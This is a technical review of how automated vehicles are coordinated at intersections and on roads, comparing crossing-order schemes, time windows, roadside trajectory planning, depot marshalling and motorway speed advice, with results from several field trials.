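A reservation ties a vehicle to a schedule, so an unexpected slowdown can invalidate the plan. In *Priority-based intersection management with kinodynamic constraints*, Grégoire, Bonnabel and de La Fortelle (2013) proposed that the central system fix only the order in which vehicles cross. Each vehicle then controls its own motion, provided it keeps to that order.

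Their argument is geometric. Let x₁ and x₂ be the distances that two vehicles have travelled along their paths. Each moment corresponds to a point (x₁, x₂) in a plane, and the points where the vehicles would overlap form a forbidden region. Since neither vehicle reverses, a safe crossing is a curve that runs up and to the right and passes the region on one side or the other. The side determines which vehicle crosses first. Infinitely many curves pass on each side, with different speeds and moments of braking. Choosing an order therefore leaves all the curves on one side available, whereas prescribing trajectories leaves only one.

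A crossing order can remain valid after disturbances that would make a planned trajectory unusable. If vehicle 1 has priority and slows down, vehicle 2 waits longer and the order still holds, while a delay to vehicle 2 doesn't affect vehicle 1. Grégoire's doctoral thesis, *Priority-based coordination of mobile robots* (2014), contrasts this with AIM, where safety depends on each vehicle following the speed profile in its reservation.

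A crossing order also takes much less data to send than a set of trajectories. Four vehicles whose paths all conflict can cross in 24 orders, so five bits are enough to specify one. A ten-second trajectory with a point every tenth of a second has 100 points for each vehicle.

The vehicles still need a rule for when to brake, since they cannot stop instantly. Grégoire and colleagues' method checks each vehicle in turn at every time step. It calculates what would happen if that vehicle accelerated as hard as possible for one step while all the others braked, and everyone then braked to a stop. If this would cause no collision and violate no priority, the vehicle may accelerate; otherwise it brakes. The researchers proved that every vehicle will cross without a collision if the time steps are short enough, provided that all the vehicles can brake safely at the start and the order is feasible,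 meaning that it does not lead to a deadlock in which each vehicle waits for another.

The proof assumes fixed paths and known positions and speeds for all vehicles. The second vehicle therefore has to find out when the first has left, which is the main drawback of sending only a crossing order. A time window gives it a forecast of when that will happen.

Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Distributed Cooperative Driving in Multi-Intersection Road Networks*, show how an order and a set of times fit together mathematically. Let t_A and t_B be the times at which vehicles A and B enter a conflict zone, and let Δ be the smallest safe interval between them. The central system has to satisfy

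t_A − t_B + M·b ≥ Δ

t_B − t_A + M·(1 − b) ≥ Δ

where b is either 0 or 1 and M is a very large number. If b = 1, the first condition always holds and the second makes B enter at least Δ after A. If b = 0, A has to wait for B. The variable b therefore sets the order, and the times follow from it. Pei and colleagues minimize the average delay, which is the assigned time minus the earliest possible one. For the car in the worked example, with 50 km/h as the speed limit, that is 6.0 − 5.0 = 1.0 second.

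Every conflicting pair adds another variable like b. Ten vehicles that all conflict with one another form 45 pairs and can cross in about 3.6 million orders. Planning for several intersections is harder still, because two vehicles may meet at one intersection and again at the next, so each plan depends on the other. To avoid solving for all the intersections at once, Pei and colleagues have each roadside unit plan its own intersection, using predictions about vehicles that will soon arrive from neighbouring ones. They assume that every vehicle is automated and stays in its lane.

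### The two planners at Ulm-Lehr

The system at Ulm-Lehr assigns both a crossing order and crossing times. Klimke and colleagues, from Ulm University and Bosch, built two alternative planners for the roadside computer. With either planner, human drivers keep their right of way under the ordinary traffic rules.

The optimization-based planner represents a plan as a list of priorities between pairs of automated vehicles, such as "A before B". Five times a second, it tries additions to its previous list. For each candidate, it predicts the next 15 seconds of traffic using a model of how drivers accelerate and which gaps they accept. It discards candidates that lead to a collision or the wrong order, then picks the one in which vehicles drive closest to the speed limit overall. Each priority in the list carries a one-second penalty, so the planner overrides the normal rules only when doing so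 saves more than one second per priority.

The learning-based planner uses a neural network that treats vehicles as points in a graph and connects those whose paths may conflict. A human-driven car's turning direction is unknown at first, so the graph connects the car to every vehicle it might conflict with until its direction becomes clear. The network learned by trial and error in a simulator to choose an acceleration for each automated vehicle. In use, about every two seconds, the planner runs a short simulation of the scene and records when each vehicle would enter and leave the conflict zone. It sends the vehicles these times and discards the accelerations.

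Both planners produce the same kind of message, which contains a point on the vehicle's route, the earliest and latest times for passing it, and the identities of the vehicles ahead and behind. The first vehicle to cross needs only a latest time for leaving the zone, the last needs only an earliest time for entering it, and those in between get both.

Klimke and colleagues simulated 480 starting situations at this junction with up to eight vehicles, once with all vehicles automated and once with half. For comparison, they used automated vehicles that received the same roadside sensor data but followed the normal priority rules. In fully automated traffic, both planners changed the crossing order in the vast majority of situations, eliminated most stops on the side road and slightly reduced the share of vehicles stopping on the main road. At 50% automation, the planners found cooperative maneuvers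 in only about a third of situations, because every possible conflict with a human driver restricted which maneuvers they could choose.

At 50% automation, as in fully automated traffic, the optimization-based planner was more efficient but left smaller safety margins. The table shows the percentage of situations that crossed two warning thresholds. The first is a gap of less than a second between successive vehicles in the conflict zone. The second is crossed when a vehicle would have had to brake harder than 3.4 m/s² to avoid a collision if the others had suddenly braked.

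| Planner | Short gap, 100% automated | Hard braking, 100% automated | Short gap, 50% automated | Hard braking, 50% automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization-based | 35.1% | 12.6% | 26.7% | 12.6% |
| Learning-based | 7.3% | 2.5% | 19.6% | 5.0% |
| None (normal priority rules) | 3.8% | 1.0% | 18.5% | 8.4% |

At 50% automation, short gaps were already common without cooperation. The learning-based planner added few more and reduced the cases that would have required hard braking. The optimization-based planner did worse because it leaves no gap between consecutive windows.

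Mertens and Buchholz's later simulations give clearer efficiency figures. They compared an improved version of the optimization-based planner with simpler rules and averaged the results over the simulated intersections, roundabouts and road narrowing.

| Method | Mean wait, 40% automated | Mean wait, 100% automated | Vehicles that stop, 100% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal priority rules | 4.6 s | 5.1 s | 30% |
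| Same rules, but automated vehicles know which others will not cross their path | 4.3 s | 3.9 s | 24% |
| First come, first served | 4.1 s | 2.4 s | 20% |
| Optimization | 4.0 s | 1.8 s | 26% |

At 40% automation, about half of the improvement came from telling vehicles which other vehicles they could ignore, which requires no central authority. In fully automated traffic, allocation made a large difference, but the simple first-come rule raised the number of vehicles getting through by 18%, compared with 19% for optimization, and caused fewer stops. The optimization exceeded its 200-millisecond computing-time limit at least once in 13.3% of the simulated scenarios, while the simpler methods always finished within 50 milliseconds.

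A planner that minimizes total delay could leave one driver waiting indefinitely. To prevent this, Mertens and Buchholz give a vehicle more weight the longer it crawls or stands still, so that its weight doubles after ten seconds.

In these simulations, short gaps became rarer with central planning, falling from 0.3% to almost none in fully automated traffic, even though consecutive windows still touched, with no margin between them. Mertens and Buchholz caution that this result depends heavily on how the in-vehicle planner is set up. When the central system leaves no margin between windows, the vehicles' own software determines the margin.

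On the public road, the two central planners performed about equally well. Klimke and colleagues made 12 runs with the optimization-based planner and 20 with the learning-based one. With either planner, the three automated vehicles averaged about 7.5 m/s (27 km/h) through the junction, compared with less than 5 m/s (18 km/h) under the normal rules. The vehicles ran different motion-planning software and received their crossing windows over a 5G network with a delay of about 15 milliseconds. The runs show that the system works in real traffic, but they give little evidence of how often opportunities for such maneuvers arise, because every run used the same basic maneuver and safety drivers brought the vehicles to their starting positions.

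### When a vehicle cannot meet its window

In the Ulm design, if a vehicle finds that it cannot meet the proposed times before it accepts them, it rejects them and the central planner starts again. In the road tests, the central planner also proposed a different maneuver when the original one became infeasible. In AIM, the vehicle itself must cancel its reservation, slow down and request another.

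Problems after acceptance are harder, and their effect depends on which vehicle is late. Suppose the car in the worked example has braked early and is approaching at 41 km/h. If it arrives at 6.5 seconds instead of 6.0, the vehicle before it is unaffected, though one waiting behind may need a new window. But if the vehicle before it is still in the zone at 6.0 seconds, it would be dangerous for the car to enter as permitted. Braking at 4 m/s², the car needs 16 metres to stop, so it must start braking at least 1.4 seconds before it would reach the zone at its current speed.

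The car can learn of the delay from a new message or from its own sensors, so its planner has to treat the start of its window as the earliest time it may enter, and still check that the zone is clear. AIM's vehicles skipped that check, which is why a single stopped car could cause a pile-up. The central system can also leave a buffer between windows to absorb small errors and delays.

### The case for and against this division

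When the central system allocates only crossing times, vehicles from different manufacturers can cooperate without sharing their planning software. The central system does not have to model each vehicle's brakes and tyres in detail, and the vehicle can respond to unexpected events within its time window without central approval. Under the Ulm design, vehicles can return to the normal priority rules when no plan is available, whereas under AIM a vehicle without a reservation has to stay out of the intersection.

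The main drawback is lower capacity. In the worked example, the car that brakes early occupies the conflict zone for about 1.75 seconds. If cars followed one another with no gap, about 2,050 could cross in an hour. A one-second margin after each car would cut that to about 1,300. Real traffic would lose less, since many vehicles do not conflict with the one before them, but the calculation shows why a planner that optimises only for efficiency will push margins towards zero. A roadside computer that prescribes whole trajectories could in principle use smaller margins, because each vehicle's position would be more predictable.

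A time window also works only for road users who can receive one. Neither Klimke and colleagues nor Mertens and Buchholz include cyclists or pedestrians in their planning. Klimke and colleagues designed their system for junctions with one lane in each crossing direction. They expect larger intersections to keep their traffic lights and need a different approach.

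## Trajectories planned by the roadside

DLR and the FZI Research Center for Information Technology in Karlsruhe tried a more centralized approach at Tostmannplatz, a large intersection with traffic lights in Braunschweig. In managed automated driving (MAD), a roadside computer plans each participating vehicle's trajectory. DLR first demonstrated the system at the end of 2025. Mizdrak and colleagues, who report the tests, believe it is the first closed-loop system of its kind on public urban roads. In a closed-loop system, the computer keeps measuring where the vehicles are and replans from there.

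### From sensor poles to a shared list of objects

The intersection has two fixed sensor poles, one mobile pole and two wide-angle cameras high on lamp posts. The poles combine cameras, radar and lidar. A computer connected to each pole turns the raw data into a list of road users, giving each one's type, position, heading, speed and a confidence score. The poles share the lists as Collective Perception Messages. They do not store or transmit images, in order to comply with European privacy law.

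Approaching vehicles broadcast their position, speed and dimensions. An optional part of the message adds a goal point a short way along the vehicle's route, the vehicle's automation capability and whether it will follow outside commands. The vehicle therefore still chooses its route, and it can presumably opt out before the roadside system plans a trajectory for it.

The roadside computer then merges all the lists. This is difficult because clocks and sensor positions are never perfectly aligned. At 50 km/h, a clock error of a tenth of a second shifts a car's measured position by 1.4 metres, and the system may count one car as two. Mizdrak and colleagues calibrated the sensors with surveyed cones in the intersection and synchronized the clocks by satellite. During operation, software corrects the remaining errors by comparing road users that two sensor platforms have both detected and finding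 the shift in space and time that makes the two lists most likely to match.

### Predicting and planning in one calculation

The planner covers automated vehicles, human-driven vehicles and pedestrians in a single simulation. It calculates a steering angle δ and an acceleration a for every vehicle, including those it cannot control:

δ = k_ψ (ψ_ref − ψ) + k_lat · e_lat

a = k_v (v_IDM − v) + k_curve · |θ_ref|

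The first equation steers the vehicle back towards its reference path. It corrects for the difference between the direction the vehicle should face, ψ_ref, and its actual direction, ψ, and for its sideways distance from the path, e_lat. The second equation brings the vehicle's speed, v, towards a target speed, v_IDM, with a further term for bends. The target comes from the Intelligent Driver Model, a common formula for how drivers follow the vehicle ahead, and falls as the gap to that vehicle shrinks. The constants k set the strength of each correction.

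The planner moves every vehicle forward by one small time step, recalculates both equations and repeats this until it reaches the end of its forecast. It assumes that pedestrians continue in a straight line at constant speed. Automated vehicles receive their simulated paths as instructions, while the simulated paths of human-driven cars serve as predictions. If a human-driven car slows down in the simulation, the automated vehicle behind it slows down too, so its instruction already includes this reaction.

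Most of the computing time is spent finding each vehicle's nearest neighbours. The software compares every road user with every other, so the time this takes grows with the square of their number N, written O(N²). Twenty road users form 190 pairs, and 40 form 780. Sorting road users by location first could reduce the growth to O(N log N), but Mizdrak and colleagues found the simpler method fast enough.

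The planner runs one simulation and sends out the result, which is far less work than comparing every possible crossing order. The trajectories take account of one another, but the method does not guarantee that they are the best available. Mizdrak and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the planner for speed and simplicity.

### Checks and fallback in the vehicle

The computer broadcasts the trajectories over a direct radio link. A vehicle gives the roadside trajectory priority over its own plan only if the vehicle is inside the area that the roadside sensors cover and the message passes the vehicle's safety checks. The vehicle keeps a fallback trajectory ready in case the messages stop.

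Mizdrak and colleagues do not specify what the checks test, although this largely determines how much protection they give. The vehicle could check that the trajectory starts at its current position and stays within its steering and braking limits. That would catch corrupted data but accept a smooth trajectory that runs into a cyclist the roadside sensors had missed. To catch an error like that, the vehicle has to compare the trajectory with what its own sensors detect, so it still needs those sensors and the software to interpret them.

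The fallback trajectory raises a similar problem. The vehicle can brake before the stop line, but stopping in the middle of the intersection may leave it in the path of other traffic, and clearing the intersection may be safer. The onboard planner then has to finish the maneuver without the roadside support that was meant to make its task easier there.

### Comfort and timing at Tostmannplatz

The researchers first simulated four automated vehicles with conflicting paths in a model of the intersection. The vehicles crossed without collisions or deadlocks. The researchers then tested FZI's CoCar NextGen and DLR's VIEWCar II, two research vehicles with different driving software, on the real road. The table shows the accelerations that Mizdrak and colleagues report for one simulated and two real maneuvers, in m/s².

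| Maneuver | Strongest acceleration | Strongest braking | Sideways acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn, simulated | 0.86 | 1.23 | Below 0.48 at least 95% of the time |
| Right turn, CoCar NextGen | 0.6 | 0.75 | Below 1 |
| Right turn, VIEWCar II | 1.1 | 1.39 | Below 0.68 |

These values are typical of a cautious human driver. Safety drivers and passengers at Tostmannplatz said they did not notice the switches between onboard and roadside control.

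The researchers also measured the delay between CoCar NextGen sending its position and receiving a trajectory that started from that position. The median was 49.1 milliseconds, the maximum was 68.9, and 95% of delays were below 60. At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels about 0.7 metres in the median time. The delay includes radio transmission and planning, so planning alone must have taken less than 69 milliseconds. It excludes the time the roadside sensors take to detect a pedestrian. The vehicle received every trajectory message sent while it was in the managed area. The delay rose during the run, probably because the growing number of perception messages filled the radio channel.

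The results show that vehicles can follow roadside trajectories comfortably in live traffic, but provide little evidence on safety or efficiency. Mizdrak and colleagues tested two vehicles at one intersection in favourable conditions, without heavy traffic, sudden obstructions of the view or deliberate radio failures, so they did not test the fallback trajectory systematically. The two right turns in the table also use different corners of the intersection, so neither vehicle had to give way to the other.

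Mizdrak and colleagues also made no comparison with vehicles planning for themselves. They consider such a comparison impossible in a real closed-loop system, because nobody can replay the same traffic with a different planner. Repeated runs would still allow a rougher comparison, like the one Klimke and colleagues made at Ulm-Lehr.

### Automated vehicle marshalling

Companies already use roadside planning in closed areas. In automated vehicle marshalling, infrastructure steers vehicles, usually empty, at low speed through factories, depots, car parks and charging stations. *Automated Vehicle Marshalling* (Schiegg, Sepulcre and colleagues, 2025) traces its development by carmakers, suppliers and standards bodies.

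*Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (Pandey, Stevens and Liu, 2026) describes two current deployments. At four BMW plants in Europe, a system from Embotech locates each car to within centimetres using lidar sensors in the factory ceiling. It sends each car a 150-byte trajectory packet ten times a second, or only 12 kilobits per second. At Emden in Germany, Volkswagen's logistics division has validated a system from Unikie in real operations. It guides vehicles through narrow lanes and into tight parking bays, and the vehicles need no self-driving hardware of their own.

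SAE's *Automated Vehicle Marshalling System*, a standard published in April 2026, assigns nearly the whole driving task to the infrastructure, which chooses the destination and route, detects obstacles, locates the vehicle, calculates its trajectory and controls its motion. The standard applies only to private areas with a fixed digital boundary.

ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Automated Vehicle Marshalling (AVM); Release 2* (2024) sets out the messages in detail. The infrastructure must first check that it is controlling the right vehicle. It can have the vehicle flash its indicators in a coded pattern and use a camera to check the pattern against the expected code. The two then exchange messages, normally every 100 milliseconds.

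The infrastructure can steer a vehicle by path control or trajectory control, but it uses only one of them for a given vehicle. With path control, the infrastructure sends a series of points, each with a position, heading, curvature and speed, and the vehicle's own controller follows them. The infrastructure also reports where its sensors last located the vehicle. That position can be several hundred milliseconds old, so the vehicle uses its wheel measurements to estimate how far it has moved since. With trajectory control, the infrastructure sends the curvature and either the speed or the acceleration for successive moments, which requires less of the vehicle.

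Under path control, the vehicle slows to a stop at the last point of its path and continues only if a new section arrives in time. To avoid an obstacle, the infrastructure can send a path around it or shorten the current one.

ETSI's optional "driving permission" is another safeguard. It contains a maximum speed, limits on curvature and an expiry time, after which the vehicle starts braking. If a permission expires half a second after the last message, a vehicle moving at 10 km/h travels 1.4 metres before it starts to brake and, braking at 4 m/s², stops after another metre. At 50 km/h, it would need 31 metres in total.

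The vehicle can refuse a path by reporting that it cannot follow it, for example because of its starting position. The infrastructure then tries another path or aborts the trip. Either side can end the drive at any time.

### Why full authority works in a depot

Pandey and colleagues examined which safety requirements apply to a planned system for parcel depots. They used the automotive standard ISO 26262, which rates a hazard by how severe the injury could be, how often people face the situation and how easily someone could prevent the harm. The lowest rating is QM, where normal quality management is enough, followed by A to D, with D the strictest. The researchers identified eight hazards, all of which could end in a collision with a pedestrian, and derived six safety goals from them.

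| Safety goal | Responsible | Under 10 mph, restricted access | 10–25 mph, restricted access | 10–25 mph, pedestrians anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent obstacle detection and avoidance | Vehicle | QM | QM | B |
| Full stop despite a single brake fault | Vehicle | QM | QM | B |
| Limits on speed and acceleration | Vehicle | A | A | C |
| Reliable, monitored radio link | Both | QM | QM | A |
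| Detection of obstacles by the infrastructure | Infrastructure | QM | A | C |
| Emergency stop always available | Infrastructure | QM | A | C |

Low speed and restricted access keep most of the ratings at QM. At less than 10 mph (16 km/h), a vehicle can stop within 10 metres, an impact is less severe and few people are in its way. The system has a record of every active vehicle, the network is private, and an unexpected stop causes inconvenience more often than danger. Even the hardest case in the table, with vehicles at up to 25 mph (40 km/h) and pedestrians free to walk anywhere, involves lower speeds than a city street with a 50 km/h limit.

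Pandey and colleagues give the vehicle its own obstacle detection and emergency braking even when the central system has full authority. The vehicle must also stop if the radio link fails or messages arrive more than three seconds late. They derive the three-second limit from a sensor range of 10 metres, which they say a vehicle covers in that time at 15 mph. At that speed a vehicle covers about 20 metres in three seconds, so it would cover the 10 metres in 1.5 seconds, without counting the distance it needs to brake.

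### A roadside unit that sends control signals

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety*, tested a design that gives the roadside even more detailed control than MAD. Its roadside unit sends each vehicle signals for steering and for acceleration or braking. DLR's Schindler (2024), in *Automated Vehicles Controlled by Smart Infrastructure*, lists "trajectory command" and "vehicle control" as separate forms of cooperation. MAD uses the first, and Yu and colleagues' system is closer to the second.

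The roadside unit continuously updates a digital model of the intersection with its own lidar data and data from the vehicles. Once within 25 metres, a vehicle hands control to the unit if the radio link is working and the conditions for remote control are met. The vehicle's onboard software, the open-source system Autoware, is in charge until then and takes over again on the far side.

A neural network chooses the control signals. Yu and colleagues first trained it on recorded traffic from real intersections to imitate drivers while avoiding actions that had little support in the recordings. They then trained it by trial and error in the CARLA driving simulator. Its reward score rose for progress and smooth driving and fell when vehicles nearly collided. A collision subtracted 50 points, and a crossing in which all the automated vehicles reached their destinations added 100.

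Yu and colleagues simulated three real sites in Japan. The Fukuoka site is an intersection with traffic lights, beyond which three lanes merge into two. In Hyogo, a ramp with a short acceleration lane joins a fast road, and in Tokushima, a side road meets a main road at a T-junction. Each simulation contained six automated and 14 human-driven vehicles, as well as pedestrians. They recorded 2,000 crossings by automated vehicles and added a fixed delay of 50 milliseconds for transmission and decision-making.

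At all three sites, roadside control led to shorter travel times, fewer conflicts and gentler braking than either Autoware in each vehicle or CARLA's simple built-in controller. However, the vehicles that used Autoware had only their own sensors, without the roadside unit's wider view. The simulation therefore does not separate the benefit of central planning from that of better information.

A trial on the campus of the Institute of Science Tokyo came closer to separating the two. One small electric car drove on the real road, while a second automated car existed only in the digital model. In both conditions the roadside unit shared what it detected, including pedestrians in a blind spot, but in one the vehicles planned for themselves. The table shows the average results.

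| Measurement | Vehicles plan | Roadside unit plans |
|---|---|---|
| Time to compute a decision | 74 ms | 42 ms |
| Distance from pedestrian after stopping | 3.2 m | 8.5 m |
| Time spent stopped | 6.8 s | 4.5 s |
| Total crossing time | 15.2 s | 12.1 s |

Yu and colleagues attribute the improvement to coordination between the vehicles, but the two conditions also used different planning software on different computers. A car that stops 8.5 metres from a pedestrian instead of 3.2 may have a planner that brakes earlier, and such a planner could also run in the vehicle. Isolating the effect of central control would require running the same trained network at the roadside and in the vehicle.

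The decision accounts for only part of the total delay under roadside control, which was roughly 180 milliseconds. Roadside perception took about 29 milliseconds, transmission 8.5 and the vehicle's physical response about 100. Moving the planner to the roadside cannot remove the physical response time, which is more than half of the total, because it occurs in the vehicle after the command arrives.

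### The case for central planning

The simplest argument for planning trajectories at the roadside is that roadside sensors can provide a wider view than a vehicle's own. Schindler, Klein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Managed Automated Driving (MAD) – a Concept for Empowering Road Infrastructure* that engineers can place roadside sensors to suit each location, whereas a vehicle has to carry equipment for every situation it might meet. But a wider view does not by itself require central planning, because the roadside system can also send vehicles a list of the objects it detects and leave the planning to them.

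The case for central planning is stronger when several vehicles have to adjust to one another. Bae, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Miniature Testbed for Validating Multi-Agent Cooperative Autonomous Driving* that it allows near-optimal decisions for the whole group, and that a roadside computer can run methods too demanding for an onboard one. The first claim follows almost by definition if the central planner knows everything the vehicles know, because it could then choose any combination of trajectories the vehicles might have chosen themselves, as well as combinations they would not have found separately.

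In practice, the central planner has less information about each vehicle. Without data on how hard a particular car can brake on a wet road, it has to assume weak braking and leave larger gaps, which can cancel the gain. ETSI's marshalling messages let a vehicle report its mass, wheelbase, maximum steering rate and other limits, which suggests how much information the planner needs. The field tests do not show whether the gain remains, because MAD's planner did not search for the best combination and only one real car drove in the Japanese trial.

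A third argument is that vehicles could become simpler and cheaper. Weimer and colleagues compare city traffic with a factory, where operators measure every important quantity, often more than once, and control production centrally. Schindler, Klein and colleagues add that a vehicle does not need most of its sensors on large parts of its route. On its project page, DLR predicts sensors on almost every lamp post and vehicles that are "simply remote-controlled". It expects the investment to pay off even with a small fleet.

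### Cost of coverage and the boundary problem

A vehicle can do without its own sensors only if roadside equipment covers every place where it would need them. Both research vehicles at Tostmannplatz carried cameras, lidar, radar and precise satellite positioning because they had to drive themselves outside the intersection. With partial coverage, owners still have to pay for onboard equipment on top of what the public pays for the roadside equipment.

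Bae and colleagues' equipment list gives a rough idea of hardware prices. Their cars are 1:15 scale models, but the lidar on their roadside pole costs $7,152 and the computer $2,988, about $10,000 for one pole before installation and maintenance. Tostmannplatz has three poles, each with several kinds of sensor.

Whether that saves money depends on the size of the area. If equipping an intersection costs €50,000 and each vehicle then needs €10,000 less equipment, a shuttle service that passes ten intersections would break even with 50 vehicles, but a city with 1,000 intersections would need 5,000 vehicles that never leave it. These figures are only illustrative, but DLR's claim about small fleets seems most plausible for vehicles on fixed routes.

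Each edge of the covered area also requires a handover. At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels the 25 metres from the edge of Yu and colleagues' control zone to its centre in 1.8 seconds, and it needs 24 of those metres to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s². Any problem with the handover must therefore be detected before the vehicle enters the zone. The delays that Yu and colleagues report exclude the time needed to find and join the Wi-Fi network, which they count as part of the handover. The handovers at Tostmannplatz were smooth, but the researchers did not deliberately make one fail.

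Liability is another objection. In a factory, one company can run the site, the sensors and the vehicles. On a public road, a roadside operator may plan a trajectory for a car that another company built and a third party owns, and each could blame the others for a collision.

In an operating area in Braunschweig due to start in 2027, DLR intends to use managed automated driving only "where required/suitable", alongside public transport, logistics and remote operation. This plan is more selective than the sensors on every lamp post that DLR envisages.

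## Speed and lane advice for whole roads and networks

A traffic management system can also make decisions that hold for minutes or kilometres and leave individual maneuvers and second-by-second driving to the in-vehicle planners. It might set a target speed for a stretch of motorway, the lane to use before roadworks or the route across a city.

A traffic centre is suited to slow decisions because they can be made with old data. At 100 km/h a car covers 28 metres per second, so its planner has to respond within about a second when the car ahead brakes. A stop-and-go wave, a band of slow traffic that forms when each driver brakes slightly harder than the one in front, develops much more slowly. It typically moves backwards along the road at around 15 km/h. A three-minute-old report of its position is therefore wrong by about 750 metres, but software can correct much of that error by predicting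 the wave's movement. A radar with a range of 100 metres would detect the slow traffic only about three seconds before the car reached it.

Speed advice also works without full compliance. If one vehicle in fifty ignores a target speed, the others can still smooth the traffic, whereas a vehicle that ignores its time window at an intersection may hit another.

### TransAID: where to hand over and where to stop

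Automated vehicles can't handle some stretches of road, such as roadworks with confusing lane markings. In these cases, the vehicle asks its driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the vehicle has to stop safely on its own. TransAID, an EU-funded project, studied how roadside advice could help with both the handover and the stop.

*Prototyping and Evaluation of Infrastructure-assisted Transition of Control for Cooperative Automated Vehicles* (Coll-Perales, Schulte-Tigges and colleagues, 2021) describes a problem when many vehicles reach such a place together: they all issue takeover requests at the same point, just before their drivers have to merge. According to an earlier study it cites, drivers can need 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again when takeovers come at irregular intervals. At 60 km/h, a car travels about 600 metres in that time.

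Roadside infrastructure can prevent a takeover by advising a speed, lane or path that lets the vehicle keep driving itself. It can also spread takeovers along the road so that neighbouring drivers do not all resume control at once. If a driver fails to respond, it can direct the vehicle to a free place to stop. The roadside unit sends each vehicle its own advice on speed, gaps, lanes, takeovers and stopping places. The vehicle can reply that it will follow the advice, that it will try if conditions allow, or that it will not.

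In earlier simulations that Coll-Perales and colleagues summarize, spreading out the takeovers raised the number of vehicles getting through by 20% and the average speed by 120%. It also reduced by 88% the likelihood that two vehicles would come within three seconds of colliding at their current speeds. Because the average speed more than doubled, the results suggest that traffic without the advice had largely broken down, so lighter traffic would probably gain less.

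The field tests took place on an airfield at Griesheim in Germany. A Kia Niro drove itself at 60 km/h towards a closed section of road and gave its driver ten seconds to take over, which the driver, as planned, never did. The car then slowed to 20 km/h and tried to park in an emergency lane, where it needed a free space 75 metres long. The researchers marked the spaces only virtually and made 50 runs with eight layouts.

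For comparison, they tested a general roadworks warning, which the car acted on 500 metres before the closed section. It travelled 166 metres while waiting for the driver and another 150 while slowing down, so it had passed any space in the first 316 metres. It then had to search with its own sensors, which the tests simulated by giving it the layout. The researchers also calculated the outcome for every possible position of one or two free spaces.

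| What the car received and did | Safe stops, field tests | Safe stops, one space (calculated) | Safe stops, two spaces (calculated) | Distance from closed section if it failed, field tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning; no search after slowing down | 12.5% | 5.5% | 13% | 161 m |
| Warning; search for up to 50 m | 50% | 16.5% | 33% | 110 m |
| Warning; search all the way to the closed section | 62.5% | 33.5% | 62.3% | 2 m |
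| Individual advice on takeover and stopping place | 100% | 100% | 100% | Never failed |

The field percentages correspond to one, four and five of the eight layouts, so they depend heavily on where the researchers placed the spaces. The perfect score for individual advice is also largely due to the set-up. The roadside unit had no sensors to find free spaces and received their locations in advance. The car did not have to react to other traffic, and it could act on the advice from 700 metres away instead of 500. A car that received an early warning with a list of free spaces could probably have chosen one itself. The tests therefore show the value of the information more clearly than the value of letting the roadside decide.

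A second comparison varied who decided when to brake. In some runs, the car followed the roadside advice and slowed to 20 km/h as soon as the driver's ten seconds had expired. It then crawled for up to 280 metres to its space, which takes 50 seconds instead of 17 at full speed. In other runs, the car accepted the same space but chose when to brake. It kept its speed until the last suitable moment and didn't have to crawl. The roadside unit had no exact figure for how quickly the car would slow down, so it had to allow a margin that the car could avoid.

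### MAVEN: speed and lane advice at traffic lights

MAVEN, an EU-funded project that ended in 2019, used similar advice at intersections with traffic lights. The signal controller advised automated vehicles on which lane to choose and what speed would bring them to the stop line on green. A car 300 metres from a light that turns green in 30 seconds, for example, can avoid stopping by driving at 36 km/h.

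The vehicles reported information such as their intended turn and whether they were complying with the advice. A vehicle may be unable to comply because it is stuck behind a slower human driver or has no gap to change lanes. The controller can run the lights without the vehicles' agreement, but it relies on their reports to correct its forecast of when each vehicle will arrive and to adjust the green phase if necessary.

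### CIRCLES: a central speed plan on a motorway

The largest road test of this division took place on Interstate 24 near Nashville in November 2022. The CIRCLES consortium, which included several American universities and carmakers, ran 100 partly automated cars in morning rush-hour traffic to dampen stop-and-go waves. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a central "speed planner" that sent target speeds over the mobile network to controllers in the cars.

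The speed planner combined two sources. A commercial traffic service supplied average speeds for road sections about half a mile long, updated every minute but roughly three minutes old. The test cars reported their own speed and position every second. Each minute, the planner predicted current speeds from the older data, corrected them with the cars' reports and estimated the speed in each lane. It then calculated a target speed for every position x by averaging the estimated speed v over a distance w ahead:

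v_target(x) = (1/w) ∫ v(s) ds, from s = x to s = x + w

Suppose traffic moves at 100 km/h for the next 500 metres and at 40 km/h for the 500 metres after that. With w = 1 kilometre, the target is 70 km/h. The car slows down early, which opens a gap in front of it. When it reaches the slow traffic, it can use up the gap instead of braking sharply, and the drivers behind it brake less too. Where the planner detected a lasting bottleneck, it added a zone of lower speeds upstream to keep more traffic from building up at the bottleneck.

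The in-vehicle controller could depart from the target for safety. One version, for cars that accepted acceleration commands, calculated three accelerations and used the lowest:

a = min(a_safe, a_target, a_anticipate)

The first keeps a safe distance, the second moves the car towards its target speed and the third anticipates the movements of the car in front. Taking the minimum means that the central target can make the car slower than its safety limit requires, but never faster. The safety limit comes from the speed

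v_safe = √(2b(h − s₀ + v_lead²/(2b_lead)))

where h is the gap to the car in front, s₀ is a minimum distance, v_lead is the speed of the car in front, and b and b_lead are the strongest braking of the two cars. If the gap exceeds the minimum by 10 metres, the car in front is driving at 54 km/h and both can brake at 6 m/s², v_safe is 67 km/h. A central target of 80 km/h would then have no effect.

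For most of the fleet, the 97 Nissan Rogues, the researchers instead built a circuit that imitated presses of the cruise-control buttons. Their software changed the speed and gap settings, while Nissan's own system still controlled the accelerator and brakes. This gave the researchers less precise control but kept the manufacturer's safety functions active. Where they sent direct acceleration commands, which bypass those functions, they had to add their own safety checks.

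### What the Nashville test measured

A set of 276 roadside cameras tracked every vehicle on about four miles of the motorway. Lee and colleagues used the data to map traffic speed and estimated fuel consumption by time and place. They did not expect so few cars to remove the waves completely, and the maps show that waves remained.

The evidence for a partial effect comes from individual episodes. On 16 November, one wave weakened as two cars with active controllers passed through it, grew as four cars with inactive controllers followed, and weakened again when several more cars with active controllers arrived. Later that morning, a patch of high fuel consumption coincided with a group of cars whose controllers were all off. The controllers were active 38% of the time that day and 78% the next, when drivers were more comfortable with them and traffic information reached the cars more reliably.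 No patches that large appeared on the second day.

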